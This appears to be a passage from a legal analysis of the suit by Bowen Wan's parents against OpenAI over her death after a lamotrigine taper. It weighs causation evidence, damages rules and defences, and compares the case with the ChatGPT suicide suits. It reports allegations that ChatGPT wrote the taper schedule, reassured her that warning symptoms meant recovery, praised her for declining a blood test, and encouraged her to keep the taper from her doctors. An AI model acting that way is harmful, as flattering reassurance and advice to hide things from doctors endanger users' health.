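The parents are probably suing under the UCL, among other claims, because they want a court to order changes to ChatGPT's medical-advice safeguards, and Lines's lawyers seek their injunction under that statute. The published accounts don't confirm a UCL claim or describe the changes in detail. Lines wants quarterly audits by an independent monitor and refusals that users can't get around when they ask about suicide methods, while Nelson's parents asked for a halt to ChatGPT Health, which connects users' medical records to the chatbot.

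In *Madrid v. Perot Systems Corp.* (2005), the California Court of Appeal held that a plaintiff can't get a UCL injunction without some threat that the misconduct will continue. OpenAI will say that it has retired GPT-4o and that its newer models are safer. The parents would need to show that current versions of ChatGPT still help patients stop essential drugs without their doctors' involvement. They could test this fairly easily by asking the new models Wan's questions, but OpenAI could fix whatever they found before the hearing.

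A judge might also prefer to leave the subject to regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents used the UCL to sue over staffing levels that they said were illegally low. The Court of Appeal agreed that a trial judge could decline the case, because enforcing the rules would have required the court to make health policy and supervise many facilities. Deciding how an AI system should answer millions of different medical questions would be at least as difficult. The parents would have a better chance if they asked for a narrow order, such as one requiring ChatGPT to involve a prescriber before it writes a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug.

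## Wrongful death and proof that the taper caused it

A court order to change ChatGPT wouldn't compensate anyone for Bowen Wan's death. To get compensation, her parents have to prove that the taper killed her and that OpenAI's wrongdoing led her to start or continue it. They could prove everything they allege about ChatGPT's advice and still lose if the evidence of causation is too weak.

### Two claims for one death

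The wrongful-death claim depends on another wrong, such as negligence or a defective product. The parents have to show that that wrong caused the death and what they lost as a result.

Section 377.60 of California's Code of Civil Procedure determines who can sue. The right belongs first to a spouse, domestic partner, children and grandchildren whose own parent has died. If the dead person left no descendants, it extends to whoever would inherit without a will. No published account mentions a husband or child, so Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu presumably qualify. They don't have to prove they depended on their daughter for money.

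Bowen's parents can claim the financial support she would probably have given them, funeral costs, and the loss of her love, company and moral support. California jurors can't award damages for the parents' grief. Bowen had been on medical leave since 2021 and had just lost her job, so OpenAI will dispute how much support she could have provided. Her parents can answer that she was their only child and a 31-year-old software engineer with decades of work ahead of her. OpenAI could also point out that she had been phoning them less often, but that argument would be risky before a jury because she was spending those hours on ChatGPT.

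A survival claim covers what Bowen herself lost before she died. A person's right to sue doesn't end with her death (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 447 (Laird)*, 2021). Under section 377.30, it passes to her successor in interest, usually the person who inherits from her. The estate's personal representative can bring the claim, or the successor can if there is no representative. If Bowen left a will in favor of someone other than her parents, that person might own the survival claim even though the wrongful-death claim belonged to her parents.

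Lawyers usually plead wrongful death and survival claims together. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists them as the last two of its seven claims, and Adam Raine's parents sue both individually and as his successors in interest. Published accounts don't name all eight claims in the Wan suit, but the demand for punitive damages suggests that one is a survival claim.

Punitive damages in a California death case ordinarily come only through the survival claim. Section 377.34 lets a successor recover the punitive damages that the dead person could have won if she had lived. The wrongful-death statute has no equivalent, and California allows punitive damages on a wrongful-death claim only when the defendant was convicted of a felony for the killing.

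Punitive damages also require some actual loss, so the lawyers will need to identify something Bowen lost between mid-January and her death. Medical bills or ChatGPT subscription fees might qualify. But compensation for those losses would be small, and OpenAI could then argue that punitive damages should also be small, because the US Supreme Court expects them to bear a reasonable relation to the compensation.

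### No compensation for her pain

The parents probably can't recover damages for what Bowen suffered during the taper. Starting in 2022, California let successors seek damages for a dead person's pain. That law expired on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and survival claims again cover only economic losses, plus punitive damages in some cases. The Daily Journal (2025), a legal newspaper, noted that this returned California to the minority of states that don't allow pain damages in survival claims.

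*California's Survival Damages Sunset*, by the law firm WSHB, explains that the filing date determines which rule applies, regardless of when the injury or death occurred. Bowen's parents filed on October 27, 2026, almost ten months after the deadline. They could not have met it, because their daughter was still alive when it passed.

The Raines and the seven plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 all met the deadline, so those families can recover damages for the pain of the person who died if they win their survival claims. The same judge may therefore have to apply different damages rules to very similar cases.

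Gordon Rees' *The End of Pain and Suffering Damages in California Survival Actions* gives two traditional reasons for the restriction. Pain is personal to the dead person and doesn't reduce the value of her estate, and an award would be speculative because she can't testify. The second reason is unconvincing here because Bowen described her symptoms to ChatGPT as they happened, so jurors would have better evidence of her suffering than they have in most death cases.

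A bill that would have helped the family stalled. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 29* (2025) originally proposed a longer extension. A September 2025 amendment shortened it to January 1, 2027, which would still have covered the Wan suit, but the bill then went to the Assembly's inactive file. The Daily Journal reported that a trial lawyers' group planned to reintroduce the measure in June 2026, but GovBuddy's *SB 29* still listed the bill as not passed in late August. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so even last-minute passage would probably have come too late for this suit.

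### California or Washington law

Some of these rules would be different under Washington law.

| Issue | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Pain before death | No damages in suits filed since January 1, 2026 | Damages available |
| Punitive damages | Available through a survival claim | Unavailable unless a statute authorizes them |
| Who brings a wrongful-death suit | The heirs or the estate's representative | The estate's representative, for the relatives |
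| Loss of a less-than-even chance of survival | No damages | Damages possible in medical malpractice cases |

Until 2019, Washington let parents benefit from a suit over an adult child's death only if they had depended on the child financially and lived in the United States. The Wans live in China, but the state legislature removed both conditions seven years before they sued.

A California judge chooses between two states' laws one issue at a time. The judge first checks whether the laws differ, then whether each state has a real interest in having its rule applied. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose interest would be harmed more if the other state's law applied.

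In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed in a California crash sued California drivers over his death. Mexican law limited the damages. The California Supreme Court applied California law because the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants, and the case had none. The Wans could make a similar argument about Washington's ban on punitive damages, since they are suing a San Francisco company over decisions it probably made there.

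A Washington appeals court has already accepted much of that argument. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a software fault in a heart monitor led to burns on a patient's heart during surgery in Everett, Washington. The manufacturer was in California and had made its decisions about the monitor there, so the court upheld punitive damages under California law. A San Francisco judge doesn't have to follow the ruling, but it would be odd to enforce Washington's ban on punitive damages more strictly than Washington's own judges do.

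OpenAI's best answer is *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma later moved to California and sued there. The California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit that barred his claim, reasoning that Oklahoma had an interest in setting the liability of companies doing business within its borders. OpenAI also does business in Washington. But its terms of use specify California law, so it would be awkward for the company to ask for Washington's, although the parents never agreed to those terms on their own behalf.

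Colliander reports that the family bases its licensing claims on California law, but no published account describes a choice-of-law passage in the complaint. The complaint doesn't need one, because a party that wants another state's law has to ask for it and show why it should apply.

The parents might want Washington law to govern damages for pain and California law to govern punitive damages. That combination is possible if the court chooses the law separately for each issue, though a judge may suspect them of picking the best parts of each state's law. If they had to choose one state's law for everything, California's would probably be better for them, because punitive damages against a company of OpenAI's size could far exceed an award for 25 days of suffering.

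### What the parents have to prove

California jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state Supreme Court adopted that test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) because it thought the older term "proximate cause" confused jurors. A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Bowen's epilepsy and the taper could both have caused her death, but the test isn't met if she would have died without the defendants' conduct.

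Jurors can't judge from common experience whether the taper killed her, so the parents need an expert. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a California appeals court held that such an expert must consider the causal link more likely than not, so testimony that the taper *could* have killed her would not be enough. The judge can also exclude an expert who is only speculating.

The parents might get some help from *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign saying so, and nobody saw it happen. The California Supreme Court made the motel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Bowen's parents could argue that ChatGPT, which allegedly praised her for declining the blood test, helped deprive them of the best evidence of her dose. The comparison is imperfect, since the motel had broken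 a specific safety law and Bowen herself decided to decline the test, but a judge might accept it for the missing dose evidence alone.

### The postmortem evidence

The medical examiner found SUDEP, a diagnosis by elimination that applies when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly, an autopsy finds no other cause, and no injury, drowning or documented prolonged seizure explains the death. It doesn't require proof that the person had a seizure just before dying. The finding therefore supports the view that epilepsy killed Bowen, but it doesn't necessarily show that she would have survived if she had been taking 400 milligrams a day.

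According to EconoTimes, the complaint gives a postmortem lamotrigine level of 0.64 micrograms per milliliter of blood, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. This is good evidence that she had taken little of the drug in her last days, but weaker evidence of what she took in January. In an adult who takes no interacting drugs, the blood level of lamotrigine halves roughly every 25 to 33 hours, so a patient with a level of 8 who suddenly stopped would reach 0.64 in four or five days. The result fits a gradual taper that ended around February 10, but would also fit a full dose until about February 7 and nothing afterwards.

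A lamotrigine level measured after death is less reliable than one measured in life. Drugs can move between organs and blood after death, so a sample from the heart may give a different result from one taken from a leg vein. About two days passed before anyone found Bowen's body, which left time for such changes. Laboratories also base their ranges on living patients. In a 1999 study of several older seizure drugs, May and colleagues found lower concentrations after death than in samples taken while the same patients were alive. The study didn't include lamotrigine, but OpenAI's expert can use it to argue against treating a low reading as exact.

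Even so, a postmortem error would have to be large to turn a normal level into 0.64. The more useful criticism is that some patients do well below the laboratory range and others have seizures within it. Bowen's doctors may have measured her level when the drug was working, and jurors would learn more from comparing 0.64 with that result than with the general range.

Low drug levels are also common among people with epilepsy who die of something else. Opeskin and colleagues (1999) found no significant difference in drug levels between SUDEP cases and other people with epilepsy who had died. The study was small, but it shows why the parents can't rely on the blood result alone.

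Pharmacy refills and the tablets left in Bowen's apartment could help establish her doses. Hair might help too, if the medical examiner kept any, because it stores traces of drugs as it grows. Williams and colleagues (2006) tested hair from 16 people who had died of SUDEP and found that their drug levels had varied more over time than those of living patients. But hair grows only about a centimeter a month, so her whole taper would occupy less than a centimeter near the root.

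### Why the type of seizure matters

The best direct evidence of how SUDEP happens comes from hospital units where doctors record patients' seizures on video. Ryvlin and colleagues (2013) collected cases of cardiac and respiratory arrest from such units around the world. In the 10 SUDEP cases with good recordings, the patient had a convulsive seizure and breathed rapidly, and then their breathing and heart function began to fail within three minutes. Doctors in these units often reduce patients' drugs to provoke seizures they can study. This practice supports the parents' theory that a taper can bring on the kind of seizure that precedes SUDEP.

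Published accounts of the Wan case don't clearly describe a convulsion. Bowen reported confusion and gaps in time, and she went silent for at least two minutes while on the phone with her father. These could have been focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain and can interrupt awareness without making the whole body convulse.

The distinction between convulsive and other seizures could decide the medical dispute. Sveinsson and colleagues (2020) compared 255 people in Sweden who died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) with 1,148 living people with epilepsy. People who had at least one generalized convulsive seizure in the previous year had about 27 times the odds of SUDEP. People who had only other kinds of seizures had no clear increase. Among those who had convulsions and didn't share a bedroom, the odds were 67 times those of people with neither risk factor.

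If the seizures that Bowen still had on lamotrigine were already convulsive, she was at high risk before she asked ChatGPT for a schedule, and OpenAI can argue that the taper added relatively little risk. If they were focal and the taper brought convulsions back, her risk may have risen greatly. Her medical records should show what her seizures were like before January. A bitten tongue, unexplained bruises or muscle pain would suggest a convulsion during the taper. The headache in her last message might also suggest one, though headaches have many other causes.

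### Studies of missed medication

In a guideline for two American medical societies, Harden and colleagues (2017) estimated that SUDEP kills about 1.2 of every 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. At that rate, the chance of dying from it in any 25-day period is about 1 in 12,000. Bowen's own chance was probably higher, because her seizures had never stopped completely. But OpenAI can't defeat causation just by showing that the risk was small. She did die, so the jury has to decide how likely it is that the taper was the reason.

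Researchers can't ethically assign people with active epilepsy to stop a drug that works and count the deaths. The available studies approach the question in other ways:

- **American insurance records.** Faught and colleagues (2008) studied 33,658 Medicaid patients with epilepsy. Death rates were 3.3 times as high during periods when patients had too few pills to cover at least 80 percent of days. The researchers counted deaths from any cause.
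- **Swedish medical records.** In a second paper on their 255 cases, Sveinsson and colleagues found that a note about not taking medication as prescribed went with 2.75 times the odds of SUDEP.
- **Placebo trials.** Ryvlin and colleagues (2011) pooled 112 trials in which patients with hard-to-treat seizures added either a new drug or a placebo. SUDEP occurred at a rate of 0.9 per 1,000 patients a year on effective doses and 6.9 on placebo.

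The trials are the most persuasive because they assigned the drug at random. In the other two studies, people who skipped their medicine may also have drunk more alcohol, slept less or had worse epilepsy. But the trials included only 20 SUDEP deaths in total, and adding a drug isn't the exact reverse of withdrawing one.

Verducci and colleagues (2019) reported similar evidence from a larger series of deaths. Of 237 cases in a North American registry, only 37 percent had taken their last dose of seizure medicine. The registry had no comparison group of survivors, so that figure can't show how much missing a dose raises the risk.

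OpenAI could cite research suggesting that lamotrigine itself is dangerous. Aurlien and colleagues (2012) studied one Norwegian county and found that SUDEP was more common among women with epilepsy who took the drug than among those who didn't. If lamotrigine caused SUDEP, stopping it might have lowered the risk. The much larger Swedish study found no increased risk from lamotrigine, so this argument looks weak, particularly for a patient whose seizures the drug had reduced.

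### From a group's risk to one death

Lawyers can turn a relative risk into a rough probability that an exposure caused a death. Relative risk, or RR, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 patients dies over some period while taking a drug as usual, and 3 in 10,000 die when they taper off it. The relative risk is 3. One of the three deaths would have happened anyway, so the chance that the taper caused any given death is two in three.

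The general formula is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. A relative risk above 2 gives a probability above 50 percent, or "more likely than not". The table applies the formula to three simple examples and to the studies of missed medication. The studies by Sveinsson and Ryvlin report odds ratios, which are almost the same as relative risks when deaths are this rare. The last column uses the ends of each study's 95 percent confidence interval, a measure of how far chance could have affected the result.

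| Basis | Relative risk | Probability of causation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1.5 | 33% | |
| Example | 2 | 50% | |
| Example | 3 | 67% | |
| Sveinsson and colleagues, missed medication | 2.75 | 64% | 37–79% |
| Faught and colleagues, missed medication | 3.3 | 70% | 68–72% |
| Ryvlin and colleagues, placebo instead of a drug | 5.9 | 83% | 43–95% |

The probability estimates from all three studies are above one half, which supports the parents' case. But two of the ranges extend below one half, and the study with the narrow range didn't measure SUDEP. The formula is also valid only if missing the medicine caused the whole difference in deaths. If heavier drinking among patients who skipped doses caused part of that difference, the true probability would be lower.

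The 27-fold increase for convulsive seizures would give a probability of 96 percent. The parents can't simply use that number, because it describes the effect of having convulsions rather than of tapering. They would first have to prove that the taper caused convulsions that she wouldn't otherwise have had.

Even a perfect study would give only an average risk. Bowen reduced her dose to zero, whereas many patients in these studies missed only some doses, which suggests that her risk was higher than the averages show. The formula can also give too low a figure when a taper kills someone who would have died of SUDEP a few years later anyway. A long study may not count that death as an extra one, even though the taper caused it to happen when it did.

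California courts don't treat a relative risk of 2 as a strict requirement. In *In re Lockheed Litigation Cases* (2004), an appeals court held that a judge can't exclude a study just because its relative risk is below 2. An expert can combine studies with facts about the patient. In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015), a man blamed his bladder cancer on a diabetes drug, and a jury agreed. The trial judge threw out the verdict because the man's expert hadn't ruled out every other cause, including smoking. The appeals court reinstated the verdict because an expert needs to rule out another cause only if there is substantial evidence for it.

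An expert for the Wans would probably follow the same method. The low blood level, the symptoms that appeared within days of the first reductions and the timing of the death all make the taper a more likely cause than it would be for an average patient who had missed doses. The main alternative is that Bowen would have died that February even on her full dose. That can't be ruled out, because people who take their medicine as prescribed also die of SUDEP, but it would then be quite a coincidence that she died within about two days of the end of a taper. On the published evidence, the parents have the stronger medical argument, and proof of convulsions would make it much stronger.

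### Would she have tapered without ChatGPT?

According to Law360, the family alleges that lamotrigine was keeping Bowen alive. Even if jurors accept that, OpenAI can argue that she would have stopped taking it without ChatGPT. She had her own reasons for stopping, she had the tablets at home, and she had already thought of secretly changing a dose in the antidepressant episode. She could also have found a tapering schedule online.

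Jurors have to imagine that ChatGPT still existed but OpenAI had done what the law required, and then ask what Bowen would have done. If the wrong was writing the schedule, they would picture ChatGPT declining to write it and urging her to talk to Poolos about the side effects. She might have written her own schedule, although her reliance on ChatGPT suggests a firm refusal could have stopped her.

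The later replies may be easier to connect to the death. Bowen kept asking whether she was safe, which someone determined to stop a drug regardless of advice doesn't usually do. A different answer to any of her worried messages might have sent her to a doctor, and the parents need to show only that one such answer would probably have changed the outcome.

The log may help show whether better advice would have changed what she did, because lawyers can check how she responded to the occasional replies that told her to talk to her doctors. If she made an appointment or paused the taper, that would be strong evidence that better advice would have worked. If she ignored those replies and kept asking until she got a more comforting one, OpenAI would have a good argument that no reply would have stopped her.

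Her question about restarting the drug is good evidence that she was willing to change her plan, but it may have come too late because she had already stopped taking it completely. Doctors often rebuild a lamotrigine dose slowly after a gap because a high starting dose can cause a dangerous rash, so resuming her tablets might not have protected her in time. Urgent medical care might have, since doctors can give other seizure drugs that work faster. The parents' expert should therefore consider whether emergency care would have prevented her death, and not only whether resuming lamotrigine would have.

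### Would telling a doctor have saved her?

The January 29 appointment was about two weeks before she died. If the taper was even, she was taking roughly half her usual dose by then, so her doctor would have had much more time to act. The blood test could have shown the drop. Poolos's public comments suggest that he would have tried to restore the dose. Lamotrigine levels usually settle within about a week of a dose change.

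Bowen could have refused, as she had resisted her father's pleas, but a doctor could have changed the dose or the drug, or written a letter asking interviewers to allow for her speech, which would have addressed her reason for stopping. The doctors will have to testify about what they would have done. Jurors should treat that testimony with some caution, because doctors tend to describe themselves at their best in hindsight.

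In California, the parents would have to show that the defendants' conduct probably caused the death, not just that it reduced Bowen's chance of survival. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), an appeals court refused to compensate a cancer patient for a delay in diagnosis that had reduced his chance of survival but probably hadn't changed the outcome. If jurors thought there was a 40 percent chance that Bowen would have told her doctor, accepted help and lived, her parents would get nothing on that theory. Washington's Supreme Court, by contrast, let a family sue in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983) over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. Washington courts have applied this rule to medical malpractice, so the parents would have to persuade a judge to extend it to a chatbot.

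OpenAI may also combine the two doubts. If the chance that the taper killed Bowen and the chance that better advice would have prevented the taper are each 70 percent, the chance that both are true is only 49 percent, assuming they are independent. California judges don't tell jurors to multiply probabilities, and few jurors would do so unprompted, but the parents would still be safer proving each link by more than a bare margin. The medical evidence seems likely to improve once experts see her records, whereas her reaction to better advice will always be partly a guess. Even jurors who think she would probably have listened would have to consider her own share of the fault and whether her choices were a superseding cause.

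## How an adult's medical advice differs from the suicide cases

Most families who have sued OpenAI over a death say that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide. Bowen Wan wanted to speak more clearly, do well in job interviews and keep her career. Because she wasn't trying to die, OpenAI can't use one of its better defenses. It does have another defense, since jurors may feel that a 31-year-old engineer who secretly changed her own medicine was partly responsible for her death.

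### The suicide and delusion suits

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from lawyers who worked on the case. Fortune (2025) reported that seven more suits followed on November 6, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. All eight suits name Altman as well as OpenAI.

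The petition to coordinate the suits, which the San Francisco Superior Court granted in February 2026, gives the users' ages.

| User | Age | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Died by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Died by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Died by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 (32 in another passage, probably by mistake) | Died by suicide |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Died by suicide |
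| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Survived delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Survived delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Survived delusions |

Three of the five people who died in the suicide cases were adults, though the widely covered Raine case involved a child. Wan's parents therefore won't be the first to argue that OpenAI should have protected an adult from ChatGPT's replies. Families of minors are still suing too, and in October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old.

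All eight cases are now in Coordinated Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The judge who granted coordination paused every case and barred motions attacking the complaints until a coordination trial judge took over. None of the eight appears to have reached a verdict before Wan's parents sued. The group has kept growing, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported that Tech Justice Law expected four more suits from mid-October to join. Wan's parents will wait behind families whose lawyers have spent a year preparing arguments about suicide.

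### What Wan wanted and what OpenAI could detect

When a user tells a chatbot that he wants to die, his goal is dangerous, and a safe chatbot should try to turn him away from it. Wan's goal was harmless, but the method she and ChatGPT settled on was dangerous, so a system that looked only for dangerous intentions would have missed the problem.

The taper may not have served Wan's goal. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, quotes a message that acknowledges Wan's slow speech and poor sleep and tells her "you must persevere". If ChatGPT wrote that during the taper, she was having the problem she had hoped to cure by stopping the drug. A careful adviser would have taken slow speech as a reason to reconsider the plan.

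In this respect Wan's case is closer to Brooks's than to Raine's. Brooks was not trying to hurt himself either, but came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he had asked ChatGPT for some kind of reality check more than 50 times and that it had reassured him each time. Wan expressed worry at least 158 times. Both users allegedly kept taking their doubts to ChatGPT, the source least likely to confirm them.

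The warning signs were different. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If that is true, the company detected the danger but did too little about it. No published account of the Wan case mentions such flags. Her messages included the name of her drug, her diagnosis, her plan to reach zero and a growing list of symptoms, but a filter built to detect suicidal language could have let all of them through.

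That could help OpenAI argue that nobody there knew Wan was in danger. It could also hurt the company, because jurors may ask why it monitored for one kind of fatal conversation and not another. Wan wrote in Chinese, so her parents' experts should check whether OpenAI's filters worked as well in Chinese as in English.

#### Safeguards that would not have helped her

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts and end any conversation about methods of self-harm. None of these measures would have protected a 31-year-old who never mentioned self-harm. Her conversations lacked a medical safeguard, such as a rule against planning a patient's withdrawal from an essential drug without a doctor.

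The Raines and their law firm, Edelson, also allege that shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. A company that removes a safeguard must at least have thought about the risk, which makes carelessness easier to prove. Wan's parents complain that a medical rule was too weak, but they have not publicly pointed to a stronger one that OpenAI abandoned.

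The earlier suits may still help the Wan family show what OpenAI knew. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of a model's safety training may degrade. The post was about people in crisis, but Wan was one of ChatGPT's heaviest users, and her taper began almost five months after it was published. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to check whether its medical safeguards weakened in the same way.

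### Suicide as a superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later event so independent that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts have long treated suicide as a likely superseding cause because the person has usually made a deliberate decision to die.

The leading California case on liability for another person's suicide is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A dead man's family alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated him until he killed himself. The Court of Appeal held that people who intend to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in a suicide. People who are merely careless are liable only if their carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, his act was an independent cause and they are not liable.

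*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a further obstacle. Kenneth Nally died by suicide at 24 after receiving counseling from pastors at his church. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who aren't therapists have no legal duty to make such referrals. The court was reluctant to extend a duty to prevent suicide beyond relationships like the one between a hospital and its patient, and it worried that liability would discourage people from offering counseling.

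OpenAI can use both *Nally*, which is about duty, and *Tate*, which is about causation, against the suicide suits. It can compare ChatGPT to a pastor who listened and argue that the user's final decision was his own. The families can reply that ChatGPT did far more than listen, and that months of conversation with it left the user unable to resist. According to the coordination petition, the four families who sued over suicides in November 2025 also rely on the California law against aiding or encouraging suicide. That law helps the families because it assumes that one person can share responsibility for another's decision to die. Shamblin's parents also cite involuntary manslaughter.

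#### Why the defense fits Wan poorly

*Tate* depends on whether the person understood that he was ending his life. Wan understood that she was lowering a dose, and ChatGPT allegedly kept telling her that the results were nothing to fear. People who ask for a dosing schedule usually want to follow it, so her taking fewer tablets was the expected result of the advice and can hardly count as an independent event that relieves OpenAI of liability. There is also no criminal to blame, unlike in the suit over the Florida university shooting.

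OpenAI would have a better argument if Wan departed from ChatGPT's schedule. The blood result doesn't rule out a sudden stop, and if other evidence showed that she quit all at once, OpenAI could argue that her own change of plan caused her death. The judge or jury would still have to consider whether the company should have foreseen that change. An anxious patient who is already cutting her dose may well skip ahead, particularly if the chatbot has been speeding up the plan.

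*Nally* might be more useful to OpenAI than *Tate*, because the company could use it to argue that ChatGPT had no duty to send Wan to a doctor. But Nally's pastors and several doctors knew he was in danger, and the doctors had examined him after an earlier suicide attempt. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped keep her doctors from finding out that she was in danger. They can argue that the company is responsible for how ChatGPT made her situation worse, without asking the court to create a duty to rescue her.

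### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine complaint in November 2025. NBC News reported that the company attributed Adam's death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's permission and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work.

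Most of this answer would not work against Wan's parents. Wan was an adult and wasn't planning to harm herself. Nothing in the published messages suggests that she disguised her purpose to get around a safeguard. She told ChatGPT her diagnosis and her drug and asked for help.

Two of the arguments have rough equivalents in Wan's case. OpenAI can point out that Wan had epilepsy long before she used ChatGPT, just as Adam had suicidal thoughts before he did. That is relevant to the medical cause of death, but a defendant who makes an existing illness more dangerous is still liable for the added harm. OpenAI can also cite the times ChatGPT told her to see a doctor, though the New York Times review found that it did so only occasionally.

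#### Using ChatGPT at her own risk

The company also relied on a limitation of liability in its terms. Users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk and not to treat its output as their only source of facts. OpenAI would certainly cite these terms against Wan's parents, since an adult can make a binding contract more easily than a 16-year-old.

California law limits the effect of such a clause. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a man crashed his new car after its brakes failed, and the dealer relied on a sales contract that limited its obligations to replacing defective parts. The California Supreme Court held that the contract did not protect the dealer from strict liability for his injuries. If ChatGPT is a product, Wan's parents could argue that the clause doesn't protect OpenAI from their strict-liability claims.

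The clause could be a greater threat to their negligence claim. A valid release signed by someone who later dies can defeat her relatives' claim as well as her own. But a California court will enforce a release of negligence only if the wording is clear, and a general statement about using a service at one's own risk may be too vague.

Another exception covers services that people can't easily do without. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital admitted a patient only after he signed away his right to sue for negligence. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, partly because a sick person is in no position to bargain with a hospital. A judge would have more reason to apply *Tunkl* the more closely ChatGPT's alleged role resembled medical treatment, although ChatGPT isn't a hospital and Wan had doctors.

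OpenAI's American terms also send most disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury, unless the user opts out. Parents generally aren't bound by an arbitration agreement that only their adult child accepted. In *Holland v. Silverscreen Healthcare* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a couple did not have to arbitrate their wrongful-death claim over neglect at a nursing facility, although their son had an arbitration agreement with the facility. OpenAI could more easily move Wan's own survival claim to arbitration, and it might think this worth trying because punitive damages ordinarily come through that claim.

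### An adult who made her own choice

OpenAI can argue that Wan exercised her right to stop taking lamotrigine, which is a better defense than misuse or suicide. She had lived with epilepsy for 17 years and, as a software engineer, was better placed than most users to understand that chatbots make mistakes. She had a specialist she could write to. She declined a blood test and continued after her father begged her to listen to her doctors.

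Jurors may find much of this persuasive. Patients sometimes decide that a drug's side effects are worse than the illness, and doctors can be too quick to dismiss them. Many adults would resent a chatbot that treated every such decision as an emergency.

But the right to choose is worth less to someone with the wrong information. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), a patient said his surgeon had not warned him of the dangers of an ulcer operation. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose serious risks because patients can't make a real decision without knowing them. Even if OpenAI had no such duty, jurors could reasonably give less weight to Wan's choice if ChatGPT had told her that her warning symptoms were signs of recovery.

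#### Dividing the blame

Wan's choices would probably reduce her parents' compensation rather than eliminate it. Until *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), California law gave nothing to an injured person who was even slightly careless. Nga Li had turned left across oncoming traffic, and a taxi speeding through a yellow light hit her car. The trial judge denied her any damages because she had been careless too. The state Supreme Court replaced the old rule with comparative fault, which reduces damages in proportion to the injured person's share of the blame.

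*Daly v. General Motors* (1978) extended the principle to strict product liability. Kirk Daly's Opel hit a freeway divider, the door opened, and he was thrown out and killed. His family blamed the door latch. The defense introduced evidence that he had been drinking and had used neither the shoulder harness nor the door lock. The court acknowledged that a person's carelessness and a product's defect are somewhat different kinds of things, but thought jurors could compare them fairly. OpenAI can therefore raise Wan's conduct against both the negligence and the product claims.

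If jurors valued her parents' losses at $10 million and assigned her 30 percent of the fault, her parents would receive $7 million. If jurors assigned her 90 percent, her parents would still receive $1 million. Washington also uses this "pure" form of comparative fault, so the choice between the two states' laws matters less here than for other damages rules.

If jurors also blame Wan's doctors, OpenAI would pay for losses such as companionship only in proportion to its own fault, under a 1986 California ballot measure, Proposition 51. Suppose that $8 million of the $10 million is for lost companionship and $2 million is for financial losses, and that jurors assign 60 percent of the fault to OpenAI, 30 percent to Wan and 10 percent to her doctors. OpenAI would owe 60 percent of the $8 million, or $4.8 million. It could also have to pay all of the financial losses except Wan's share, or $1.4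 million, for a total of $6.2 million. The parents would have to seek the remaining $800,000 from the doctors. OpenAI could argue that the doctors were partly at fault even if the parents never sued them.

OpenAI could also try to blame Qun Wan, who knew early in February that his daughter was cutting her dose. Any fault of his would reduce his own damages but not his wife's. The argument seems weak and unwise because he was in China and, by his account, told his daughter to listen to her doctors, which is what the family says ChatGPT should have done.

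#### How much blame for the secrecy?

The most damaging fact for Wan is that she hid the taper from people who could have helped. Her parents reply that ChatGPT advised her to hide it. If jurors believe that, OpenAI would be asking them to blame a user for doing what its product recommended. Patients aren't normally careless for following a doctor's bad advice. OpenAI would answer that a chatbot isn't a doctor and that Wan knew it.

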